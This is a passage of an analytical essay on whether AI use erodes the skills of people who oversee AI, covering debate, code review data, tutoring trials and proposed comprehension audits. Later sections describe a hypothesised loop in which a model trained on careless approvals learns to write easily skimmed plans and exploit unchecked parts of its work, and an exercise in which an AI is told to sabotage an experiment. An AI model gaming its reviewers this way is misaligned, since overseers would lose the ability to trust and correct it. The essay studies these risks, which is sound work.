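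Debate also has to keep working as AI systems improve. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that compared four kinds of contest between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. For a given gap in ability, the overseer was most likely to succeed in debate, but its chances fell in all four contests as the stronger system improved. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 experiments with AI judges that debate did not consistently beat answering the question directly unless the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

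The results with human judges support the claim that debate protects oversight from a loss of domain facts, but only for judges who were careful and undecided and could rely on the evidence they saw. If answer engines mainly leave people with fewer facts, debate could make up for much of the loss. It would help less if people had also had less practice judging sources, which the nutrition diaries suggest is possible. None of these experiments tested the claim directly, which would require teaching the subject to some judges but not others, then having both groups rate some answers without a debate and judge debates about others.

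## Whether the effect reaches the people who oversee AI

A pharmacy student who learns less because she uses an answer engine weakens oversight only if she, or someone who learned the same way, later checks AI systems. Link (4) of the argument is the assumption that this happens. The Pew and Reuters Institute surveys covered the general public, not people in oversight jobs, so most of the evidence on this link is indirect.

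### Who oversees AI

AI developers use the judgments of at least four groups of people. The table gives a rough estimate of each group's exposure, inferred from the kind of work its members do, not from survey results.

| Who judges | Do they learn the subject through answer engines? | Does their skill predate answer engines? | Does their work keep it in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid raters | Probably, when a question falls outside their field | Depends on age and background | Partly, since rating an answer is easier than writing one |
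| Domain experts, such as senior doctors | Mainly for new developments | Usually | Yes, if they still handle some cases without AI |
| Engineers and researchers at AI companies | Probably often, for new tools and unfamiliar code | Often for programming, less so for recent methods | Less and less, as AI writes more of the code |
| Ordinary users whose approval goes into training | Yes, often in the same conversation they are rating | Depends on age and background | Seldom |

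A senior doctor who audits AI diagnoses learned medicine long before answer engines existed. She could still lose skills, as the fall in adenoma detection among Polish doctors may show, but her successors might never learn those skills in the first place.

AI safety is too young a field to have many such veterans. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) recruited ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to judge research proposals. Nearly all of that experience dates from after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The dates don't show how the researchers learned about AI safety, and they may have learned programming and statistics earlier.

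Ordinary users are the most exposed to this effect, and nobody selects them as raters. They often ask an AI about a subject because they don't know it, then rate the answer. One user's rating has little influence, but combining many ratings won't correct an error that most users miss.

### The irony of automation

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation. The more an automated system does, the less its human operators practice, so they are least prepared in the rare situations when they are needed most. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply this to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. They conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer."

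An agent produces plans, reasoning and code faster than anyone can read them, and it regularly stops to ask for permission. After enough requests, people stop looking closely at what they approve. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Over time, developers become less familiar with the code they are supposed to review.

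Some of this is fatigue, which a break would cure, and some is a loss of skill. The argument does not depend on answer engines, because a programmer could learn everything she knows from printed manuals and still lose her understanding of code that an agent writes for her. If Mitchell and colleagues are right, AI weakens oversight in a way that has little to do with how people search.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent expects the user to authorize actions while a long plan is under way. This is a good reply for agents but a weaker one for answer engines, which, like search engines, return text for the user to evaluate and take no action.

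*The oversight paradox*, a July 2026 opinion article from the World Economic Forum, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI instead of writing her own, and suggests that she will lose her feel for what a contract leaves out. But reviewing is also practice, and she might get better at spotting common faults if she found out which ones she had missed, though many reviewers rarely find out. The AI users in Shen and Tamkin's programming experiment read plenty of code and still fell furthest behind on debugging.

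### A minimum level of understanding

Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that oversight fails abruptly once a person's understanding falls too low. They define a "Cognitive Integrity Threshold" as the least a person must understand about a task, in a given role and with AI assistance, to oversee it meaningfully. Below the threshold, the person still has the authority to stop the AI but cannot tell when to use it.

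Someone could lose a good deal of skill and still be an adequate overseer, because the threshold does not require being able to do the whole job by hand. According to Lin and colleagues, a software developer need not remember a programming language's exact syntax, but must be able to work out how a program could fail. A doctor who uses AI to diagnose patients must be able to list possible causes, notice contradictions and recognize when a case needs escalating.

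Lin and colleagues expect a sudden failure because the AI makes up for gaps in people's understanding as long as cases are routine. A reviewer of medical answers might approve hundreds of ordinary ones, then get one about a patient who takes three medicines, where the AI's answer misses how two of them affect the kidneys. She needs to understand the mechanism to catch the error, and the earlier answers gave her no sign that she doesn't. A more accurate AI doesn't remove the danger, because rarer failures give her fewer chances to discover what she has forgotten.

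This argument for a threshold is not based on a measurement, and a decline can be steep without being sudden. Suppose that catching an unusual error takes five pieces of knowledge. A reviewer who has a 90% chance of knowing each one will know all five 59% of the time. If that chance falls to 70%, she will know all five only 17% of the time. A moderate loss of knowledge therefore reduces her success rate by more than two thirds, although there is no point at which it suddenly collapses. For an error that takes only one piece of knowledge, the same loss lowers her success rate from 90% to 70%.

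### AI-written code and its reviewers

Link (4) is easiest to observe in software development at AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Anthropic also estimates that its model Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026. Under Anthropic's definition, a person must supervise such work and approve the result, but does not have to understand it.

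Some staff at AI companies say they no longer closely follow the work that models do for them. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that researchers are "losing the ability and the will" to take ownership of work done by models. He also wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize they have no idea what they have been doing. These are a few individuals' accounts, and they mix lost ability with lost motivation and lack of time.

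It is worth keeping lack of time separate from lack of skill. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines the "oversight gap" as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. The gap can widen because reviewers understand less, or because there is more to review. A simple formula shows how the two combine:

share of errors caught = share of outputs reviewed × chance of catching an error in a reviewed output

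Suppose a reviewer reads every output and catches half of the errors. She would catch only a quarter if she had time to read just half of the outputs, or if she read them all but was half as good at spotting errors. Hiring a second reviewer of the same ability to read the other half would make up for the lack of time, but a second reviewer would not make up for the lack of skill if both people miss the same errors.

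Bodkin and colleagues collected relevant data from 2,135 open-source code repositories belonging to 224 organizations that develop AI. Contributors to these projects propose changes, which other people can review before the project accepts them. The researchers compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026.

| | Early 2024 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed changes with traces of AI use | 0% | 17% |
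| Median lines of code from a regular contributor per quarter | 6,260 | 17,720 |
| Share reviewed by another person: accepted changes without traces of AI | About 80% | About 80% |
| Share reviewed by another person: accepted changes from very high-volume accounts | About 50% | Below 30% |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines: changes without traces of AI | 4.0 | 1.8 |
| Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines: changes with traces of AI | None detected | 1.4 |

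People reviewed about the same share of ordinary changes as before. The review rate was typically 8 points lower for changes with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the researchers gave more weight to projects with more contributors. Review was much rarer for 42 accounts that each got at least 300 changes accepted in one quarter. These accounts' share of all accepted changes rose from 5% to 15%. The researchers identified them by volume alone, so some of their code may not be AI-written.

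Growth in the volume of code could explain most of the fall in comments per line. If reviewers wrote as many comments as before on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would drop to 35% of its old level. It dropped to 46% for changes without traces of AI and 36% for changes with them. The comparison is rough, because the growth figure covers 337 regular contributors while the comment figures cover everyone. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which give reviewers little to comment on.

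These figures suggest that reviewers spread about the same attention over far more code, but they provide no evidence that reviewers have become worse at finding errors. Measuring that would require testing what reviewers understand, such as through the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. Open-source projects may also differ from the private code of the leading AI companies, where AI does more of the work.

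### Selection, training and assistance

One reply to the argument is that overseers are not a random sample of the public. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, which means an organization assigns people to the role and trains them. An employer who tests applicants can turn away those who learned too little, whatever the reason.

Selective hiring does more to maintain the quality of overseers than the number available. If a developer hires only people who score at least two standard deviations above the current average on a test of unaided error detection, and scores follow a bell curve, about 2,300 people in every 100,000 qualify. If answer engines lowered everyone's score by 0.3 standard deviations, about 1,100 would qualify. The people hired would be about as good as before, but the developer would have about half as many to choose from while the amount of AI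 output is growing quickly.

A hiring test also measures skill only once, so it would not detect a decline in an engineer's coding skill over the following three years. And it doesn't cover the ordinary users who rate answers or approve an agent's actions.

Another reply is that unaided ability may no longer matter much, because overseers will have AI tools to help them. Suppose an AI tool flags 60% of errors, and the reviewer finds half of the rest herself. Together they catch 80%. Some years later, the tool flags 80% of errors and the reviewer, who is out of practice, finds only 40% of the rest. Together they now catch 88%, so oversight has improved even though her unaided ability has fallen.

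The improvement does not extend to errors that the tool always misses, such as mistakes it shares with the system under review. The reviewer used to catch 50% of these errors and now catches 40%.

### Whether AI can take over the checking

If AI systems could do all the checking, it would not matter what human overseers had learned. AI already does some of this checking. One OpenAI researcher, whom Bodkin and colleagues quote under the pseudonym roon, said that staff have little choice but to use one copy of a model to read another's output.

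AI does this kind of work best where there is a clear measure of success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in August 2026 that AI agents had found ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small language models, such as deception and sycophancy. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models chose experiments and learned from the results on eight open-ended AI research problems. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best human attempts, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. In both studies, the AI could test an approach and see how well it worked.

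Researchers get no such feedback when they judge whether a research plan is worth pursuing. Baig and colleagues point out that many questions in AI safety have no clear-cut measure of progress, so in *TASTE* they tested whether models agree with experienced researchers. The ten researchers they recruited scored research proposals written by an AI model, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other, and a model has to pick the preferred one.

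Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best of the models they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest scored within the range that guessing could produce. Even 60% is not clearly better than guessing, because if all 19 models had guessed, the top score on 92 pairs would still be about 60%. Fable 5 did improve from 48% to 60% when it had more time to reason, which is some evidence of real ability.

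The human standard is also weak. Before any discussion or filtering, the experts agreed with each other on only 53% of comparisons, close to the 50% expected by chance. The 77% figure is for pairs that the researchers selected because the difference seemed clear. In the first round, each expert had 90 minutes to read and score 15 proposals, or six minutes per proposal. One commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to reach a considered opinion.

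A similar benchmark, *SoundnessBench* (2026), suggests that an AI checker's strictness can depend heavily on its instructions. Llama 3.3, an open model from 2024, identified only 5% of the proposals that experts considered weak when given a standard prompt. With a harsher prompt it identified 56%, but it also rejected 26% of the strong ones. Newer models may do better, but someone who can recognize a weak proposal still has to choose the prompt.

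AI can therefore replace human checkers most easily on tasks with measurable results. The remaining tasks depend on judgment, and it is uncertain how much better people would oversee them if everyone had learned more. Experts who disagree about half of all proposals already have the facts that a better search would have given them.

### Counting the errors that get through

A fall in people's ability to catch errors does not necessarily mean that more errors get through, because AI systems also make fewer of them. The number missed is

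missed errors = outputs × error rate × (1 − share caught)

The table compares a starting point with two later situations in which reviewers catch half the share of errors they used to.

| Per 1,000 outputs | Errors | Share caught | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 (10%) | Half | 50 |
| Later, with a much better model | 40 (4%) | A quarter | 30 |
| Later, with a slightly better model | 80 (8%) | A quarter | 60 |

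With the much better model, fewer errors get through even though the reviewers have become much worse at catching them. The break-even point is a model error rate of about 6.7%. By this calculation, the risk from poor oversight rises with an AI's capability, as the World Economic Forum article claims, only if the model's error rate falls by less than a third while reviewers get this much worse.

The result changes again if the much better model is so cheap and fast that people use it for 3,000 outputs instead of 1,000. In that case, 90 errors go unnoticed. The number of missed errors has nearly doubled even though the error rate has fallen by more than half.

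The count can also mislead because it treats all errors alike. Suppose that 2 of the original 100 errors are severe, each doing as much harm as 100 minor ones, and that the much better model makes fewer minor errors but just as many severe ones. Reviewers at first miss 49 minor errors and 1 severe one, which together do as much harm as 149 minor errors. Later they miss an average of 28.5 minor errors and 1.5 severe ones, equivalent to 178.5 minor errors. They now miss 40% fewer errors, but the harm from missed errors has risen by about 20%. Bainbridge's irony makes this more likely, since people have the least practice in handling rare and unusual failures.

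Missed errors can do further damage if developers use people's approval to train the next model. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired or out-of-practice overseer approves plans quickly, especially fluent ones. If training treats her approval as a sign of success, the system learns to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. She then finds it even harder to notice problems, so her approvals become a worse guide to quality. An agent might also learn which parts of its work people seldom inspect.

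Nobody has yet shown that this loop operates in a real system, and Mitchell and colleagues present it only as a possibility. The loop would be weaker if developers checked approvals before using them for training. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI systems, which reduces the influence of human approvals, both careless and careful.

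The loop can occur even if overseers get no worse at catching errors. Suppose the model at first makes 100 errors per 1,000 outputs, and reviewers catch 50 of them. Training on their judgments reduces errors of the kinds they catch from 50 to 20, but it also rewards the kinds they miss, which rise from 50 to 60. The model now makes 80 errors per 1,000 outputs and reviewers catch a quarter of them, the same share as with the slightly better model in the table, although their ability has not changed. A company that counted only the errors its reviewers reported would see an improvement, even though more errors were getting through.

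## Ways to keep the user's effort and understanding

If people learn less from AI answers because the AI does the work for them, they should learn more when they do some of that work themselves. Remedies that give work back to the user therefore also test this explanation. If a remedy makes people work harder and they still learn no more, something else probably causes part of the loss, such as wrong information or less time spent reading.

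### Committing to an answer first

Prediction (d) was that answer engine users fall less far behind if they commit to an answer before reading the AI's. Giebl's experiments come close to testing this, but the students thought before using a search engine, not an AI.

In AI design, "cognitive forcing" features make people think before they accept advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) describes an experiment in which 199 people looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but on a quarter of the questions it picked the wrong ingredient. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used versions with cognitive forcing, such as a delay that gave them time to form their own answer.

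| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Accepted the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of people who were right when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI still did much better on the same questions. It did not raise overall accuracy, so it must also have led people to reject some good advice. Judging from the figures, when the AI was right, people were right about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% without it. Forcing is worthwhile for a reviewer if missing an error does more harm than raising a needless objection.

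Users rated the versions with forcing as more complex (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They also rated them slightly lower for trust and willingness to use the system, but those differences could be due to chance. Across the experiment, people who liked and trusted the AI more did worse when it was wrong. A company that chooses its design by user ratings could therefore choose the one that lets more errors through.

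The experiment measured how well people detected errors with the AI's help. It included no later test without the AI, so it cannot show whether thinking first helped anyone learn.

### Hints and questions in place of answers

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) did include such a test. Nearly 1,000 students at a high school in Turkey took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced on a set of problems, and then they took an exam on similar problems without help.

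During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had a tutor built on GPT-4 that worked much like ChatGPT and would give answers. A third group of classes had a version with instructions to give hints and hold back the full solution. The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports results equivalent to these average scores:

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
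|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28% | 32% |
| Tutor that gave answers | 42% | 27% |
| Tutor that gave hints | 65% | 32% |

Compared with the textbook group, students with the answer-giving tutor did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on the exam. Students with the hint-giving tutor did 127% better in practice and about the same on the exam. Holding back the answers therefore removed the harm to exam scores, as the effort explanation predicts.

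However, the two tutors also differed in accuracy. The hint-giving tutor's instructions included the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes. The other tutor was right only 51% of the time when the researchers asked it for answers, so its students might have done badly on the exam because it had taught them wrong methods.

Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing problems the tutor often got wrong with ones it usually got right. Its mistakes greatly lowered students' scores on the practice problems but had little effect on their scores on the matching exam problems. Their estimates imply that about two thirds of the exam loss would have remained if the tutor had never been wrong, although that figure is imprecise. The students' most common message was "What is the answer?", which also suggests that many skipped the work.

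The hints did not teach students more than a textbook did. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, called this result unexpected in Tech & Learning's *High School Math Students Used a GPT-4 AI Tutor*. The data are compatible with the hint group's exam scores being anywhere from about 9% below the textbook group's to 7% above. Students also misjudged their learning. Those with the hint-giving tutor thought it had improved their exam performance, and those with the answer-giving tutor did not notice that they had done worse.

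In other trials, AI help has also raised practice scores more than exam scores. In *Chat-Based Support Alone May Not Be Enough* (2026), students who got early access to an AI tutor for mathematical proofs did better on their homework, but their scores on two midterm exams were not significantly different from other students' scores. Hints look more useful when the alternative is no help. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) found that hints written by ChatGPT improved learning among 274 people compared with no hints.

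A fairer test of the effort explanation gives everyone the same AI and changes only how they use it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) identifies six experiments that come close to this, including the one in Turkey.

| What the researchers changed | Effect on later test scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Instructed the tutor to withhold answers (the trial in Turkey) | 0.18 higher |
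| Gave learners a structured sequence of prompts | 0.78 higher |
| Gave learners written guidance on using the AI | 0.22 higher in one experiment, no gain in another |
| Required learners to take notes | 0.13 to 0.14 higher |
| Replaced ChatGPT with a tutor that guided learners in steps | No clear difference |

Four of the six experiments found a gain, which supports the view that how people use an AI affects what they learn. But the comparison was with other AI users, so the gains do not show that people learned more than they would have without AI. In the experiment where written guidance did not raise scores, it still led students to paste in fewer questions, so getting people to copy less is apparently not always enough to raise scores.

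A chatbot can also ask the user guiding questions. In a four-week study of news pictures, Rani and colleagues sorted the chatbot's behavior into 21 strategies and correlated each with how well people spotted fakes. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy during the conversation (r = −0.18) and higher accuracy on new items afterward (r = 0.29), the pattern expected of a desirable difficulty.

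The evidence for that pattern is weak. The later correlation has a p-value of 0.047, and in 21 tests about one result would fall below 0.05 by chance. The chatbot asked guiding questions in 40 of the 48 cases, so the result depends heavily on the other eight. Accuracy before people talked to the chatbot was also higher in the cases with guiding questions (r = 0.46). Rani and colleagues suggest that people had learned from the questions in earlier weeks, but the chatbot may have asked more of them when someone was already good at the task. Not every prompt to reflect seemed to help. People tended to do worse after the chatbot asked how confident they were (r = −0.42).

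### Study modes and ordinary ChatGPT

AI companies now build this idea into their products. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks guiding questions and works through a problem in steps, according to Campus Technology's *New ChatGPT Study Mode Guides Students Through Questions* (2025). Google's Gemini has a similar feature called Guided Learning. That October, *Towards AI Agents for Course Instruction in Higher Education* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet systematically evaluated such modes in live classrooms.

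OpenAI has since run its own trial with more than 300 college students who were preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some used one of two versions of study mode, and the others used ordinary online resources without AI. TechDefused's *OpenAI launches framework to track how AI affects student learning over time* reports that study mode users scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. Durham University's *OpenAI says AI is good for learning* reports that they did not gain in neuroscience. OpenAI's *Understanding AI and learning outcomes* describes a longer trial that is under way.

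The trial compared study mode with no AI, so we cannot tell whether the guiding questions caused the gain or ordinary ChatGPT would have done just as well. Contractor and Reyes found a gain of similar size without study mode, in an experiment with 211 undergraduates. The students had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Some could use AI, and the rest had only traditional resources.

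On a test immediately afterward, the students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points (13%) higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. More students in the AI group broke the rules during this test, which might account for about a fifth of the gain. On a test a week later, nobody broke the rules and the AI group was still 3.9 points ahead (p = 0.068).

Both groups spent about the same time on the task, but the AI group spent less of it writing and more of it reading and searching. The AI group, if anything, learned more, which counts against the idea that learning suffers whenever AI removes effort. The result fits better with the earlier evidence that reading time matters and that AI users fall behind mainly when they stop sooner. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside a laboratory may use AI to save time instead.

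How students used the AI may also have mattered. A week later, those who had used it mainly for explanations scored 0.24 standard deviations above the group without AI, while those who had it do the work for them scored 0.24 below. The second group had only about seven people, and students chose how to use the AI. Still, the difference is in the same direction as in the trial by Liu and colleagues, where people who asked for hints went on to do better than people who asked for answers.

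### Links, self-testing and the user's own conclusion

Some remedies have people compare sources themselves again. Links make this possible but don't require it, and adding them did not restore depth of learning in the experiment by Melumad and Yun. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the students who compared sources had instructions to check.

Testing oneself later has much better support, since it uses the testing effect. A pharmacy student could close the app, write down which medicines ibuprofen interferes with, and check her answers in a few minutes. But self-testing should also help people who learned from web pages, so it might raise everyone's scores without closing the gap between searchers and AI users. For the same reason, its success would be only weak evidence about whether the work of searching matters.

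The remedies that worked may differ from those that failed in whether the user had to produce the conclusion. Students with the hint-giving tutor still had to solve the problem, and students who took notes had to decide what the main points were. Links, by contrast, come with a summary that already states the conclusion. The guided version of Althea let people explore the evidence but gave its own interim verdict, which may be why it did not help them judge new claims later.

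This idea fits the generation effect, but it does not explain every result. The tutor that guided learners in steps presumably left them more to work out than ChatGPT did, but they learned no more than ChatGPT users. The successful hint-giving tutor was also more accurate than the tutor it outperformed. To test the idea directly, researchers could show everyone the same evidence and AI verdict, but have half of them write down their own verdict before seeing the AI's. A week later, everyone would judge new claims without help.

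### Keeping reviewers in practice

A student who wants to learn can accept a slower tool, but the same delay holds up a reviewer's queue and costs her employer money. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that interfaces for overseeing AI agents deliberately slow people down at important points. They also want organizations to train overseers to recognize fatigue, rotate them between tasks, and preserve their skill in the work itself.

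Regular work without AI is the most direct way to preserve that skill. Bastani and colleagues note that the US Federal Aviation Administration similarly advised pilots to use autopilot less so that they would keep the skills they need when it fails. If AI makes an engineer three times as productive and she works without it one day in five, her weekly output falls from 15 days' worth of unaided work to 13, or by about 13%. The loss on this schedule cannot exceed 20%, however productive AI makes her.

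Checking everything by hand works poorly when time is short. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops in which experts in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI that had graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline cases or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to grade badly. The workshops recorded how participants felt about these approaches but did not compare how many errors each one caught.

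Another measure is to plant known errors among the items a reviewer checks. Saunders et al. and McAleese et al. did this in their experiments on AI critiques. In routine use, reviewers would also find out which planted errors they had missed.

Planted errors can also make it worthwhile to keep checking a good model. In the earlier cost-benefit example, the student stopped checking when the model's error rate fell to 4%, because a 3-minute check saved her only 1.8 minutes on average. Suppose a supervisor plants errors in 3 more answers out of every 100, and missing one loses her as much time as missing a real one. With 7 errors per 100 answers, a check saves her 3.15 minutes on average, so she checks everything and catches 3 of the 4 real errors instead of none. She spends 300 minutes checking and loses 60 to the real error she misses, for a total of 360 minutes compared with 240 minutes of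 rework before, so catching the three real errors takes her about two extra hours.

Measuring a reviewer's skill precisely takes many planted errors. If she catches half of 50, her true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 64%. Code reviewers in the study by McAleese and colleagues spent about 50 minutes on each example, so 50 planted errors would take a full working week. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, which is hardest for the rare and severe failures that matter most.

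*Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes a related exercise called oversight red-teaming, in which a company tells an AI to, for example, sabotage an experiment, then checks whether its oversight systems catch the attempt. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this mainly tests automated oversight, not whether the people involved understand the work.

### Comprehension audits

Lin and colleagues propose regular checks of what overseers understand without AI. Bodkin and colleagues turn this into a procedure for AI companies, which they call a comprehension audit. An auditor picks one piece of research and development, such as a finished experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The people responsible then get short notice of a meeting that is much like a thesis defense and might last up to ninety minutes. They may use AI to find and display their work but not to analyze it or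 answer questions.

The auditors expect a thorough understanding of how the work is designed, how the software behaves and why the team made its main decisions, and good familiarity with the results and analysis. Nobody has to explain a model's behavior beyond what the field understands. A team passes if, for each important aspect, at least one member can answer adequately, so one engineer may know the training data and another the software.

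A team with gaps in less important areas gets a conditional pass and a deadline for closing them. A team with a serious gap in a central area fails. It must then stop developing that piece of work, and the company must pause the release of any system that depends on it, including for internal use, until the team can show that it understands the work. After repeated failures, the unit responsible loses its authority to release anything, and the company has to withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal, and the results are not supposed to count against individuals in their performance reviews.

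The company would audit only a sample of its work. If a share f of all projects would fail, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a quarter of projects would fail an audit, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If only 5% would fail, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance.

No company has tried these audits, and Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that the grading rules need refinement. They estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, or roughly 45 and 7 hours per audit. The estimate excludes the time auditors need to learn how the company works and the time staff would spend understanding work they now simply approve. This extra work by staff may slow the company the most, but it is also the main benefit, because an engineer who expects an audit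 has a reason to work out her own explanation of what the AI did. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked an automated system more carefully.

An audit tests whether people understand their work, not whether they would notice a mistake in it. Under the proposed rules, errors of scientific judgment do not count as failures of comprehension, so a team could explain a flawed experiment clearly and pass. A company could also plant errors in the same teams' work to find out whether people who pass audits catch more of them than people who fail.
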